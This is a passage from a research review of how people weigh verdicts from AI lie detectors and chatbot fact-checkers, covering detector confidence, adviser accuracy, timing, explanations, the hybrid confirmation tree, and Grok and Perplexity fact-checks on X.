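| Truth, poorly confident (+14.5) | +19 | +15 | +15 | +12 |
| Truth, moderately confident (+24.5) | +21 | +21 | +14 | +16 |
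| Truth, confident (+34.5) | +26 | +26 | +22 | +20 |
| Truth, very confident (+45) | +30 | +32 | +22 | +24 |

As the accurate detector became surer of a lie, people's answers moved towards "lie", from +3 to -19. Their answers did not go as far as the detector's verdict, but a confident accusation persuaded them more than a hesitant one. If people rejected confident accusations, their answers would have moved towards "truth".

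The model's predictions are less than 4.5 points from each average on a 100-point scale. Its largest errors are around the middle, where answers jump by about 10 points between the least confident "lie" and the least confident "truth". People seem to respond to whether the verdict is "lie" or "truth" as well as to its level of confidence.

The best evidence for real rejection is at the top of the poor detector's column. As its "lie" verdicts went from confident to very confident, the average answer rose from -7 to -6, whereas the model predicts a fall of about four points. This could easily be chance, because each average comes from fewer than about 200 widely scattered answers.

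People did not respond less to the detector's confidence when it said "lie" than when it said "truth". For every 10 points of added confidence, the accurate detector moved their answers about 5 points towards "lie" or 4 points towards "truth". The poor detector moved them about 2 points towards "lie" or 3 points towards "truth". These differences could also be due to chance.

### What the detector's confidence was worth

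In this experiment, the detector's confidence was unrelated to whether its verdict was correct. The researchers assigned confidence levels at random and created errors by flipping a verdict to the other side of the scale. The 89% detector was therefore right 89% of the time whether its verdict was "very confident" or "indecisive".

If the slider is read as a probability, the best answer to any verdict from the accurate detector was 39 points from the middle, on the side of the verdict. After "lie" verdicts, people's average answers ranged from +3 to -19, so they relied on the detector too little at every confidence level. They came closest to the best answer when the detector was most confident, which is when, according to the paper's title, they go wrong. Participants could not have known that the best answer was the same at every confidence level, because nothing told them that the levels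 were random.

For the poor detector, the best answer was only 4 points from the middle. People's average after a very confident "lie" was -6, almost exactly right, although many individual answers must have been far off. Staying 40 points away from a confident accusation is sensible when the detector is barely better than a coin toss. People believed this detector's "truth" verdicts too readily, with averages between +11 and +22 where +4 was justified.

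### Overconfidence, truth bias and the cost of accusing

People in the study overrated themselves. Those who knew that their detector was right 89% of the time gave an average rating of 5.95 on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better), slightly above the midpoint. People who rated themselves higher also made judgments that differed more from the detector's verdicts (correlation 0.34). They gave these ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying the judgments they had just made.

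Other tasks show a similar pattern. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who were confident in their own planning used less of the AI's advice, while those confident in the AI used more. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who were confident in themselves were less likely to hand a task over to an AI, but their beliefs about the AI's accuracy mattered more.

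Overconfidence can explain why people give a detector too little weight, but it applies equally to "truth" and "lie" verdicts. When Loconte and colleagues controlled for the self-ratings, the difference between the two kinds of verdict hardly changed. The only rating that correlated with the direction of people's deviations was their opinion of the average human, and the correlation was weak (0.18). The published abstract accordingly refers to people overestimating humans' abilities, whereas the preprint referred to people overestimating their own.

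Truth bias explains the direction better. In the averaging model, this bias is the reader's own view of +11 to +16, which is much closer to a typical "truth" verdict than to a typical "lie" verdict. That figure is inferred, because nobody in the experiment judged the statements without a detector.

Accuracy, as measured by the AUC, fell from 0.90 to 0.76 because people mixed their own views into a good ranking, and those views varied from one statement to the next with little relation to the facts. Truth bias does not explain this drop, because the AUC depends only on the order of the statements, and moving every rating 14 points towards truth would leave that order the same.

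In the earlier experiment, people free to overrule the classifier had an AUC of 0.49, against 0.75 for the classifier alone. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that truth bias caused the drop, but no cut-off between "truth" and "lie" could have made those people's ratings useful. They also cite as evidence that judges moved lies further towards truth than they moved honest statements. Averaging the classifier's score with one's own view would also produce this pattern, because the classifier had already placed the lies nearer the deceptive end, so moving back towards that view took a larger adjustment. The difference disappeared in the group whose slider always started at 50.

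The remaining explanation is that people avoid accusing others of lying because of the social consequences. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) attributes Loconte and colleagues' results to this reluctance. But participants in Loconte and colleagues' experiment had no relationship to protect, and the writers lost nothing by being called liars. The experiment did not measure reluctance, which could have affected the answers only as a habit from ordinary life.

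Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's game-show experiment also counts against a general resistance to accusations. Predicting that a contestant would steal the prize usually meant predicting a broken promise. For clips that the algorithm rated very likely to end in a steal, participants put the chance of stealing at 43.7% without a flag and 64.7% when they saw the flag first, a rise of 21 points. A flag for a very likely split lowered their estimate of the chance of stealing by only about 11 points, from 37.4% to 26.7%.

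Averaging fits these numbers too. If participants read the two flags as an 80% and a 20% chance of stealing, they gave both a weight of about 0.6. The accusing flag moved them further because it was further from what they already thought. These percentages are guesses, since participants saw no figures, but the result suggests that people take an accusation about as seriously as reassurance when an accusation carries no penalty. When it takes £2 from a stranger, as in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, reluctance to accuse may well add to the effect. Researchers could test this by varying the penalty while keeping the statements and verdicts the same.

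People do accept some harsh judgements from machines. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which experts were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh decision when they believed it came from AI rather than a person.

### Confident advice in other tasks

Research on other kinds of decisions generally finds that people follow AI more when it is confident. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people answer 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and decided whether to change their own. The AI was right half the time, while people in a pilot study answered about 26% correctly on their own.

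Participants were more likely to accept confident advice, even when it was wrong. When the AI expressed high confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer rejected its correct one about half as often as they accepted it (a stubbornness score of 0.53). When it expressed low confidence, they rejected the correct answer about six times as often as they accepted it (5.96). Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but by only 2 when it didn't.

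Much of the apparent conflict between this result and that of Loconte and colleagues comes from how the studies measured deference. Fregosi and colleagues counted whether people switched to the AI's answer, whereas Loconte and colleagues used a slider to measure how far people's final ratings were from the detector's. Someone who moves from +14 to -19 after a verdict of -45 has gone from believing the writer to suspecting a lie. That would count as accepting the advice in the puzzle study, but as a 26-point deviation on the slider.

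People also seem to expect an AI to be more accurate when it is more confident. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people predicted over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was correct, based only on its stated confidence. Participants started with this assumption, but with immediate feedback they learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. When higher confidence instead meant lower accuracy, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. Lie detection seldom provides immediate feedback, so a user may never discover that a detector's confidence is misleading.

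An AI's confidence doesn't always have a large effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that it did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers in a question-answering task. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were surer of their own decisions when the AI was more certain, but by at most about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

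### Verdicts that people ask for

The averaging model also helps to explain why people who buy a verdict usually follow it, while people who are simply shown one often don't. In Loconte and colleagues' experiment, the average answer after a "lie" verdict was only slightly on the deceptive side of zero. If people that close to zero have to choose between "truth" and "lie", small differences between them will determine their answers, and many will choose "truth". After a "truth" verdict the average was around +20, which leaves much less doubt. This matches the imbalance von Schenk and colleagues found among people who saw the verdict without asking for it.

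Buyers followed both kinds, which suggests they gave the verdict much more weight. They do not seem to have started out much more suspicious, judging by the people who asked for a verdict and did not get one. In the planning study, too, when people requested the AI's advice, 53% of their final answers were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 5% when they declined it. The people who asked tended to be less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI, and these beliefs also predicted how closely they followed the advice.

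Loconte and colleagues suggest that telling people how accurate and confident a detector is can discourage them from blindly following an accusation. Their experiment cannot show this, because every participant received that information and none had chosen to consult the detector. Judging by their data, a confidence score would probably restrain accusations mainly when it was low. With the accurate detector, people still leaned slightly towards believing a statement after a low-confidence "lie" verdict, but leaned clearly towards judging it a lie after a very confident one.

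## When people follow a detector that is worse than they are

People who follow a poor detector can end up worse off than if they had never seen it. They could avoid this, and avoid losing accuracy by overriding good detectors, if they knew how accurate each detector was, but outside an experiment they seldom do. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Haimanti Bhattacharya and three colleagues gave people AI advisers of different quality and told only some participants how good their adviser was.

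### Good and bad advisers

The researchers used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show that began in 1956. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, such as an army captain who climbed mountains. The real captain had to answer the panel's questions truthfully, while the two impostors could lie. When the panel asked how high Mount Whitney is, one contestant said 20,000 feet, another 14,400 and the third 14,496. A reader who picks a contestant at random will be right one time in three.

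GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, picked the real person in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers used its answers to create three advisers, each with its own set of five transcripts. The weakest adviser was right on one of its five transcripts (20%), the middle one on two (40%) and the best on three (60%).

The researchers then recruited 545 Americans through Prolific and gave each person one set. Participants guessed who the real person was in each transcript and stated their confidence. Next they saw the AI's guesses and could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. A correct final answer on one randomly chosen transcript earned them $3. About half the participants learned how many of the five transcripts the AI had got right, while the others knew only that an AI had made the guesses.

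| Adviser's accuracy | Known to participants? | First guesses correct | Switched to the AI's answer | Final answers correct | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | -4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | -0.4 |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | -2.2 |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

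The paper's text reports the change in the second row as a gain of 0.4 points, but its figures show a loss. The changes for the 40% adviser are small enough to be due to chance.

Only the 20% adviser was clearly worse than the people it advised. Participants who did not know its accuracy switched to its answer 98 times, and their correct answers fell from 137 to 116 out of 455. Those who knew its accuracy switched 62 times and lost only two correct answers overall. A difference that large between the two groups' losses would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

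When participants did not know the adviser's accuracy, they relied on all three advisers about equally. They relied too much on the adviser that was 20% accurate and too little on the one that was 60% accurate. People with the best adviser gained about 10 points, but would have gained more than 20 by always taking its answer.

Even the 62 switches by people who knew that the AI was right only once in five are hard to justify. If the AI's answer has a 20% chance of being right, the other two answers share the remaining 80%. Someone who had guessed blindly and disagreed with the AI therefore had a 40% chance of being right, and switching to the AI's answer cut that to 20%. The best way to use such an AI is to rule out its answer, but the experiment did not let participants move to a third answer.

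Each adviser had its own transcripts, so comparisons between advisers also reflect how hard the transcripts were. People's first guesses on the weakest adviser's set were right only 28% of the time, below chance, so the transcripts that misled GPT-4 probably misled people too. The effect of stating the accuracy is clearer because both groups read the same transcripts. But each adviser had only five transcripts, and a different selection might have produced a larger or smaller loss.

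### What people expected of the AI

At the end, participants estimated how many of the five transcripts the AI had judged correctly. Those who had not been told its accuracy guessed 2.7 on average for the 20% adviser, 2.8 for the 40% adviser and 2.9 for the 60% adviser. These guesses equal an accuracy of 54 to 58%, which was about right only for the 60% adviser. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that people relied too heavily on weak advisers because they overestimated the advisers' accuracy.

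For each additional correct answer that participants expected from the AI, their probability of switching was about 4.4 percentage points higher, after adjusting for their confidence and how difficult they found the transcript. People with the 20% adviser overestimated it by 1.7 answers, so as a rough estimate, correcting their expectations should have reduced switching by about 7.4 points. Stating the adviser's accuracy reduced switching by 7.9 points, which is close to that estimate.

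The same calculation predicts a fall of 3.6 points for the 40% adviser, but switching fell by 7.2 points. Participants' overconfidence may explain the difference. They were about 60 to 65% confident in their first guesses, although only 35% of those guesses were right. Someone who expects to be right 60% of the time will think little of a 40% adviser, even if it is as good as they are. Stating a detector's accuracy can therefore put people who overrate themselves off a useful one.

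People who had switched often might have rated the AI highly afterwards to justify switching. To test this, the researchers asked further groups of about 30 people to estimate the AI's accuracy before seeing its guesses, and paid $1.50 for a correct estimate. These groups also expected the AI to get about three out of five right. However, being asked first changed how often people with the weakest AI switched, so these sessions support the finding about expectations but don't replicate the main result.

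In the *Golden Balls* experiment, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy did not tell participants how accurate the flags were either. Participants thought that about 62% of the "very likely to split" flags and 57 to 60% of the "very likely to steal" flags were correct. At that level of confidence, the algorithm was right in 79% of its split predictions and 64% of its steal predictions. People in both experiments therefore assumed an accuracy of around 60%, overestimating the weak detector and underestimating the good one.

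### Showing the verdict before or after

The *Golden Balls* algorithm was better than its users. It used contestants' facial expressions, voices and words, and details such as their age and the size of the prize. It correctly predicted 65.6% of choices by contestants it had not been trained on. Viewers without its help predicted 53.5% correctly, and those who were told after each clip what the contestant had done were no more accurate.

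The main experiment compared about 200 people who saw no flags with similar groups who saw flags before or after the clip. Three in four flags were correct.

| | No flag | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in predicted chance of stealing between the two kinds of flagged clip | 6 points | 38 points | 16 points |
| Correct predictions, "very likely to split" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
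| Correct predictions, "very likely to steal" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |

The researchers attribute the effect of timing to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Viewers who see the flag first may watch the clip for signs that it is right, whereas those who see it afterwards compare it with the opinion they have already formed. Participants' accounts fit this explanation. Seventy-one percent of those who saw the flag first said they had followed the algorithm or combined its advice with their own view, compared with 35% of those who saw it afterwards.

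Laziness does not seem to be the reason, since both groups spent about the same time on each clip. People who saw the flag first also did not think it was more accurate.

An early flag helped here because the algorithm was good. Participants would have had no more warning if most of the flags had been wrong. An early flag from a weak detector would therefore probably have misled them more than a late one, though neither experiment tested this directly. Making a first judgement may limit the damage from a weak detector, but it does not prevent it. Participants in the *To Tell the Truth* experiment always committed to a guess before seeing the AI's, and they still did 4.6 points worse with the hidden 20% adviser.

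Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also compared 13 studies of algorithmic advice. The advice influenced decisions in the nine studies that presented it early but had little effect in the four that presented it late. The studies covered topics as different as medical scans and criminal sentencing, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Explanations

If a detector gives reasons for its verdict, people might be able to recognise when it is wrong. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan tested this in 2019 with genuine and fake hotel reviews. Their detector was right 87% of the time, while people judging alone were right 51%. Some participants saw only an explanation, such as example reviews or a heatmap shading the words that influenced the detector's verdict. Others saw the verdict alone, with an explanation or with a statement of the detector's accuracy.

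Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed these data. They compared each form of help with the same alternative method, so their results also show roughly how the forms compare with each other:

| Help given | Accuracy compared with the verdict alone |
|---|---|
| Verdict and stated accuracy | about 13 points higher |
| Verdict and heatmap | about 11 points higher |
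| Verdict and examples | about 8 points higher |
| Verdict and random heatmap | about 7 points higher |
| Explanation without a verdict | about 4 to 7 points lower |

These figures are uncertain by several points, but the random heatmap most likely helped by making people follow the verdict more often, since its shading carries no information about whether a review is genuine. Following the detector more often raises people's accuracy when it is right 87% of the time, but would lower it if the detector were worse than they are.

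Newer work gives little reason to think explanations help people reject bad advice. In a master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) asked people to judge short news-style items before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Some participants also saw markings that showed how much each word had contributed to the verdict. When the AI was wrong, about 61% of final answers agreed with it, with or without the markings. This figure includes answers from people who had made the same mistake before they saw the verdict.

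People seemed to move towards wrong advice less when the marked words were revealed one after another. Adding a cue meant to discourage people from following mistakes lowered their agreement with wrong advice further, but it may also have lowered their agreement with correct advice. The statistical evidence for both effects is weak, partly because the AI was wrong on few items.

Berger and colleagues looked at 16 versions of AI advice that came with explanations or accuracy information, on tasks involving hotel reviews, skin cancer, and beer and book reviews. They found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Dermatologists who saw explanations did no better than when they saw only the AI's diagnosis.

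### Judging separately

Stating a detector's accuracy, changing the timing of its verdict and explaining the verdict all leave one person to decide whether to trust it. The hybrid confirmation tree removes that decision. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), by an overlapping team, found that this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among people and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgements. Berger and colleagues then compared it with showing people the AI's advice, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements. They simulated the method by pairing answers from people who had judged without AI. It was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The largest gain was over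 showing people only the AI's verdict, on Lai and Tan's hotel reviews.

The tree does better because people seldom change their minds. When the AI correctly disagreed with them, people who saw its advice took it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the tree sided with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People and AI often make the same mistakes, so a second person may repeat the AI's error.

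Overall, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same for other detectors, the two methods would be equally good at an AI accuracy a where:

10.4 × a = 11.9 × (1 − a)

This gives an a of about 53%. If the AI is less accurate than that, people would do better to see its advice and mostly ignore it. The AI in the ten datasets was right 77% of the time overall, well above this threshold. The closest case to a weak detector was a chatbot that judged headlines correctly 52% of the time, counting "unsure" as wrong. The tree did 3 points better than advice in that case, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

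In theory, even a detector that is worse than its users can be useful in the tree. If p is each person's accuracy, a is the AI's accuracy and their mistakes are unrelated:

accuracy of the tree = p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. The total is higher than p whenever a is above 50%, however accurate the people are. If people are right 70% of the time, a detector that is right 60% of the time raises accuracy to 74%, while one that is right 40% of the time lowers it to 66%. Shared mistakes would make the results worse.

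For lie detection, the main difficulty is finding a second person who can tell lies from truth. On the hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the detector 87%, so by the formula the tree would be right about 70% of the time. People who saw the detector's verdict and its stated accuracy did about 6 points better than the tree. The tree also needed a second person for 49% of the reviews.

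The tree's advantage for accusations is that nobody is called a liar based on the detector alone. If it combined the weekend-plans classifier with the average human judges from Bond and DePaulo's review, and their mistakes were unrelated, it would catch about 62% of lies and falsely accuse 38% of honest people. One person judging alone would catch 47% and falsely accuse 39%, and the classifier alone would catch 81% and falsely accuse 47%.

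### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Tested on lies with | Effect with a weak detector | Effect with a better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating its accuracy | Game-show transcripts, hotel reviews | Loss cut from 4.6 points to 0.4 | None at 60% accuracy; large gain at 87% |
| Asking for a first judgement | Game-show clips | Not tested directly | Less reliance and a smaller gain in accuracy |
| Explaining the verdict | Hotel reviews | Not tested on lies; no clear protection with news items | Gain in accuracy |
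| Judging separately | Hotel reviews, by simulation | Not tested on lies; unclear with headlines | Better than the verdict alone, worse than a verdict with stated accuracy |

Telling people the detector's accuracy is the remedy with the best evidence, since it is the only one researchers have tested on lies with both weak and good detectors. Loconte and colleagues' participants, who all knew their detector's accuracy, also gave less weight to the poor detector. But the accuracy figure in the *To Tell the Truth* experiment described the AI's performance on the same transcripts that participants were judging. A real detector's published accuracy comes from other material and may not apply to the statements people use it on. Lai and Tan's results suggest that people respond strongly to a high accuracy figure, so an outdated or exaggerated figure could increase overreliance.

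People can be asked for their own judgement before they see the detector's verdict even when no figure for its accuracy is available, but this makes them rely less on correct verdicts as well as wrong ones. Yao cites earlier research in which interfaces designed to make people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance, although users liked them less.

Separate judgements need no published figure either, but the method helps only if the detector is better than chance on the material being judged. It has also not yet been tried with people who are working together to judge lies. The second judges in the simulation did not know that they were settling a disagreement. In an office they probably would, and knowing that one of the two earlier judgements was "lie" may make them more suspicious of the statement.

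## Fact-checks by chatbots and the claims of political opponents

In the experiments so far, readers had little reason to prefer one verdict over another, but people reading political claims may want an ally's claim to be true and an opponent's to be false. If people accepted only the verdicts that suited their side, automated fact-checking would do little to settle political arguments.

In most experiments, people move towards a chatbot's verdict even when it goes against their side, and even when the chatbot leans towards the other side. People's party has more influence on which chatbot they consult than on how they respond to its verdict, though it can affect their response when they know the chatbot's name.

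### Requests on X

Most of the field evidence comes from X, formerly Twitter. Users there can tag Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in a reply to a post and ask a question such as "@grok is this true?" Grok answers publicly, usually within minutes. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar bot on the site.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) made the largest count of these requests in *@Grok Is This True?*, which they have revised several times. According to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), the latest version, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 English-language requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. The February 2026 version counted 1,671,841, or 7.6% of everything users asked the bots.

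The February version also reports that people who requested fact-checks from Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. So Democrats mostly checked their opponents and Republicans mostly checked their own side, though this may partly reflect whose posts are most visible on X. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters had in earlier research.

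People use Grok for more than checking facts. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used a language model to classify 169,137 exchanges from the chatbot's first three months on X. Users wanted general information in 36.6% of the exchanges, asked Grok to verify something in 17.8%, and used it in a debate in 12.5%, for example by asking who was right. More than three-quarters of users asked Grok only once. Returning users used it for debate more often than one-time users did (18.6% against 10.3%).

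In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) go further and describe Grok as an arbiter in polarised disputes. They grouped 182,707 conversations by topic and found that national politics, wars and arguments over vaccines were among the most common. In one example, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok named one. But users who raise political topics are not always asking for a ruling, and Bobek and colleagues' figures suggest that such requests are a minority.

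Some requests are insincere. A user can tag Grok under an opponent's post to mock its author, expecting the bot to call the claim false. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". A language model classified 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. This is an upper limit on the share that were mockery, since a rhetorical question can also express surprise or agreement.

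Even so, Grok did not usually contradict the posts that users doubted. It judged 51.4% of the 19,042 posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true, and leaving out insincere requests raised the figure only to 53.2%. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of the claims people question are false, similar to the mix in most lie-detection experiments. The base-rate problem, in which most "lie" verdicts are wrong because lies are rare, is therefore less severe for fact-checks that users request, but it would return if a platform checked every post automatically.

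### How far the bots agree with each other and with fact-checkers

Someone who disliked Grok's answer could ask Perplexity instead and would often get a different one. In the February version of their paper, Renault and colleagues report that the two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both checked. One bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false on 13.6% of the posts, and they differed less sharply on the remaining third.

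Professional fact-checkers disagree about these posts too. For the latest version of the paper, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3, the model in use at the time, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. In the February version, which used 100 posts, the figures were 54.5% and 64.0%. The gap shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, and more than half of that change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers.

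These rates are much lower than the near-complete agreement between PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* on President Trump's statements, but that comparison covered only claims both had chosen to check. Users of X ask about whatever they come across, including jokes, predictions and claims that are partly true. The low agreement means that competent checkers would disagree about many of these posts, so a reader who rejects Grok's answer is not necessarily being partisan.

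Newer chatbots do fairly well on claims that are clearly false. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and the monitoring company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. Some questions were leading, such as one that asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries at the top of search results did so less often, but still more than half the time.

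### Naming the chatbot

In the February version, Renault and colleagues also describe an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies.

Democratic and Republican participants responded differently to a fact-check when researchers told them it came from Grok, but not when they were told it came from Perplexity. This suggests that a chatbot's reputation can make people resist its verdicts. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, whereas Perplexity has no comparable political image.

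In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) told some participants that AI had helped to produce a fact-check and others that people had produced it. Across three experiments with 3,978 people, fact-checks still helped readers tell true claims from false ones when they knew that AI was involved. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans saw fact-checks of posts by other Republicans. It suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation from their own side.

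### Left- and right-leaning chatbots

Grok and Perplexity differ in more than reputation, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a chatbot's politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two chatbots that differed only in their politics. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched the web. One could use only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to express the matching outlook. Every answer began with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and had to cite at least three of the permitted outlets and, if possible, a fact-checking source such as Snopes.

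The researchers recruited 705 Americans for two experiments. Each person rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the headlines were false, and half favoured one party while the other half favoured the other. Participants then asked a chatbot at least one question about each headline and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used one of two chatbots for four headlines and the other chatbot for the rest. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it throughout.

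The participants saw lists of example outlets for each chatbot, such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones* for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Most judged each chatbot's politics correctly, though nobody had told them that the chatbots had political leanings. The table gives the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

| Headline | Verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
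|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | -0.96 | -1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | -0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" | -0.78 | -0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | -0.49 | -0.66 |

A chatbot's "true" verdict raised trust in a headline and a "false" verdict lowered it, whether or not the verdict was correct. No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change may come from being asked again. But that could not explain why trust in true headlines rose by almost a point after a "true" verdict and fell by almost a point after a "false" one. Participants rated only the headlines, so the results do not show whether a verdict also changes trust in the person who posted them.

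The chatbot's politics made little difference to participants' trust in headlines. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot was on the participant's political side, but He et al. call the gap negligible. Trust in false headlines did not measurably change with how far participants thought the chatbot's politics were from their own.

There was one exception, which concerned true headlines that favoured the other side. The researchers measured two distances on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative: from the participant to the chatbot, and from the participant to the headline. According to their model of the first experiment, each extra step between participant and chatbot changed the rise in trust by:

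0.099 − 0.051 × distance to the headline

When a headline is two steps from the participant's politics, each step between the chatbot's politics and the participant's has almost no effect on how much the chatbot raises trust. When the headline is four steps away, each step reduces the rise by about 0.1 points. A chatbot four steps away would then raise trust by about 0.4 points less than one that shared the participant's politics, which is a large part of the average rise of 0.93. For example, a conservative who reads good news for Democrats would be less convinced that it is true by a liberal chatbot than by a conservative one.

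The formula probably overstates this effect, because it assumes every step matters equally. When He and colleagues sorted the answers into groups, the only clear difference for distant headlines was between chatbots that seemed moderately distant and very distant. The most like-minded chatbots were not clearly better than either. The second experiment did not show the pattern, but most people in it had chosen a chatbot on their own side, which left few cases to compare.

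For the second experiment, He and colleagues write that trust in a false headline fell less when the headline suited the participant's politics. But the coefficient in their model, +0.157 for each step of distance, means that trust fell less when the headline was further from the participant's politics. The model's result is more plausible, because people tend to distrust an opponent's false headline from the start and so have less trust to lose. If it is right, the chatbots' "false" verdicts changed people's minds most about their own side's falsehoods.

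Politics had a small effect partly because the two chatbots usually gave the same verdict. The left-leaning one labelled 88 to 91% of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80 to 91%, depending on the experiment and on whether the headlines were true. Both also cited the same kind of fact-checking source. Participants seldom saw a chatbot reach a conclusion that only its own side would accept. The experiments show that people will accept a sound verdict from a slanted source, but they are weaker evidence of how people respond when the slant changes the verdict.

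### Wrong and inconclusive checks

People also followed the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by about a point, as much as it rose after a correct verdict. People resisted somewhat more when a chatbot called a false headline true, and trust rose by only 0.45 and 0.27 points in the two experiments.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to do more good than harm. Suppose that half the headlines are true, that the chatbot always answers "true" or "false", and that it is right with probability a for both kinds of headline. The gap between people's average trust in true headlines and in false ones then changes by:

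a × (0.93 + 0.78) − (1 − a) × (0.96 + 0.45)

A chatbot that is right 90% of the time widens the gap by 1.4 points, and one that is right 60% of the time widens it by about 0.5. People would be better off without a chatbot that is right less than about 45% of the time. These estimates assume that people follow an inaccurate chatbot as readily as an accurate one. That seems realistic when they don't know how accurate it is, because participants in the *To Tell the Truth* experiment relied on good and bad advisers about equally.

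An older experiment shows that a chatbot can be good at spotting falsehoods and still fail to help. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT, whose verdicts were "true", "false" or "unsure". Participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them false. Some rated each headline's accuracy, while others said whether they would share it. According to PsyPost, the researchers assigned people to see no fact-checks, ChatGPT's fact-checks or human ones, or to choose whether to see ChatGPT's.

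ChatGPT identified false headlines accurately, but its fact-checks did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. It did worse on true headlines, labelling only 15% of them "true", according to He and colleagues. People were less likely to believe true headlines that it wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false ones when it said it was unsure. Readers may have taken "unsure" to mean that the headline had passed a check.

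In the study by He and colleagues, chatbots labelled 80 to 91% of true headlines correctly, and their fact-checks helped. The chatbots could search the web and were told to consult fact-checking sources. Access to good evidence probably accounts for much of the improvement. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of later tests, mainly recommends connecting language models to a curated database of evidence.

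In both newer experiments, "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's "unsure" had increased belief in them. This may be because "unverifiable" suggests a fault in the claim, while "unsure" suggests a gap in the chatbot's knowledge. The newer chatbots also gave reasons, which may have included grounds for doubting the headlines. For true headlines, "unverifiable" lowered trust in one experiment and raised it slightly in the other.

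Grok gives readers on X less evidence than the chatbots in these experiments did. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. Someone who suspects a verdict is biased therefore often has no quick way to check it.

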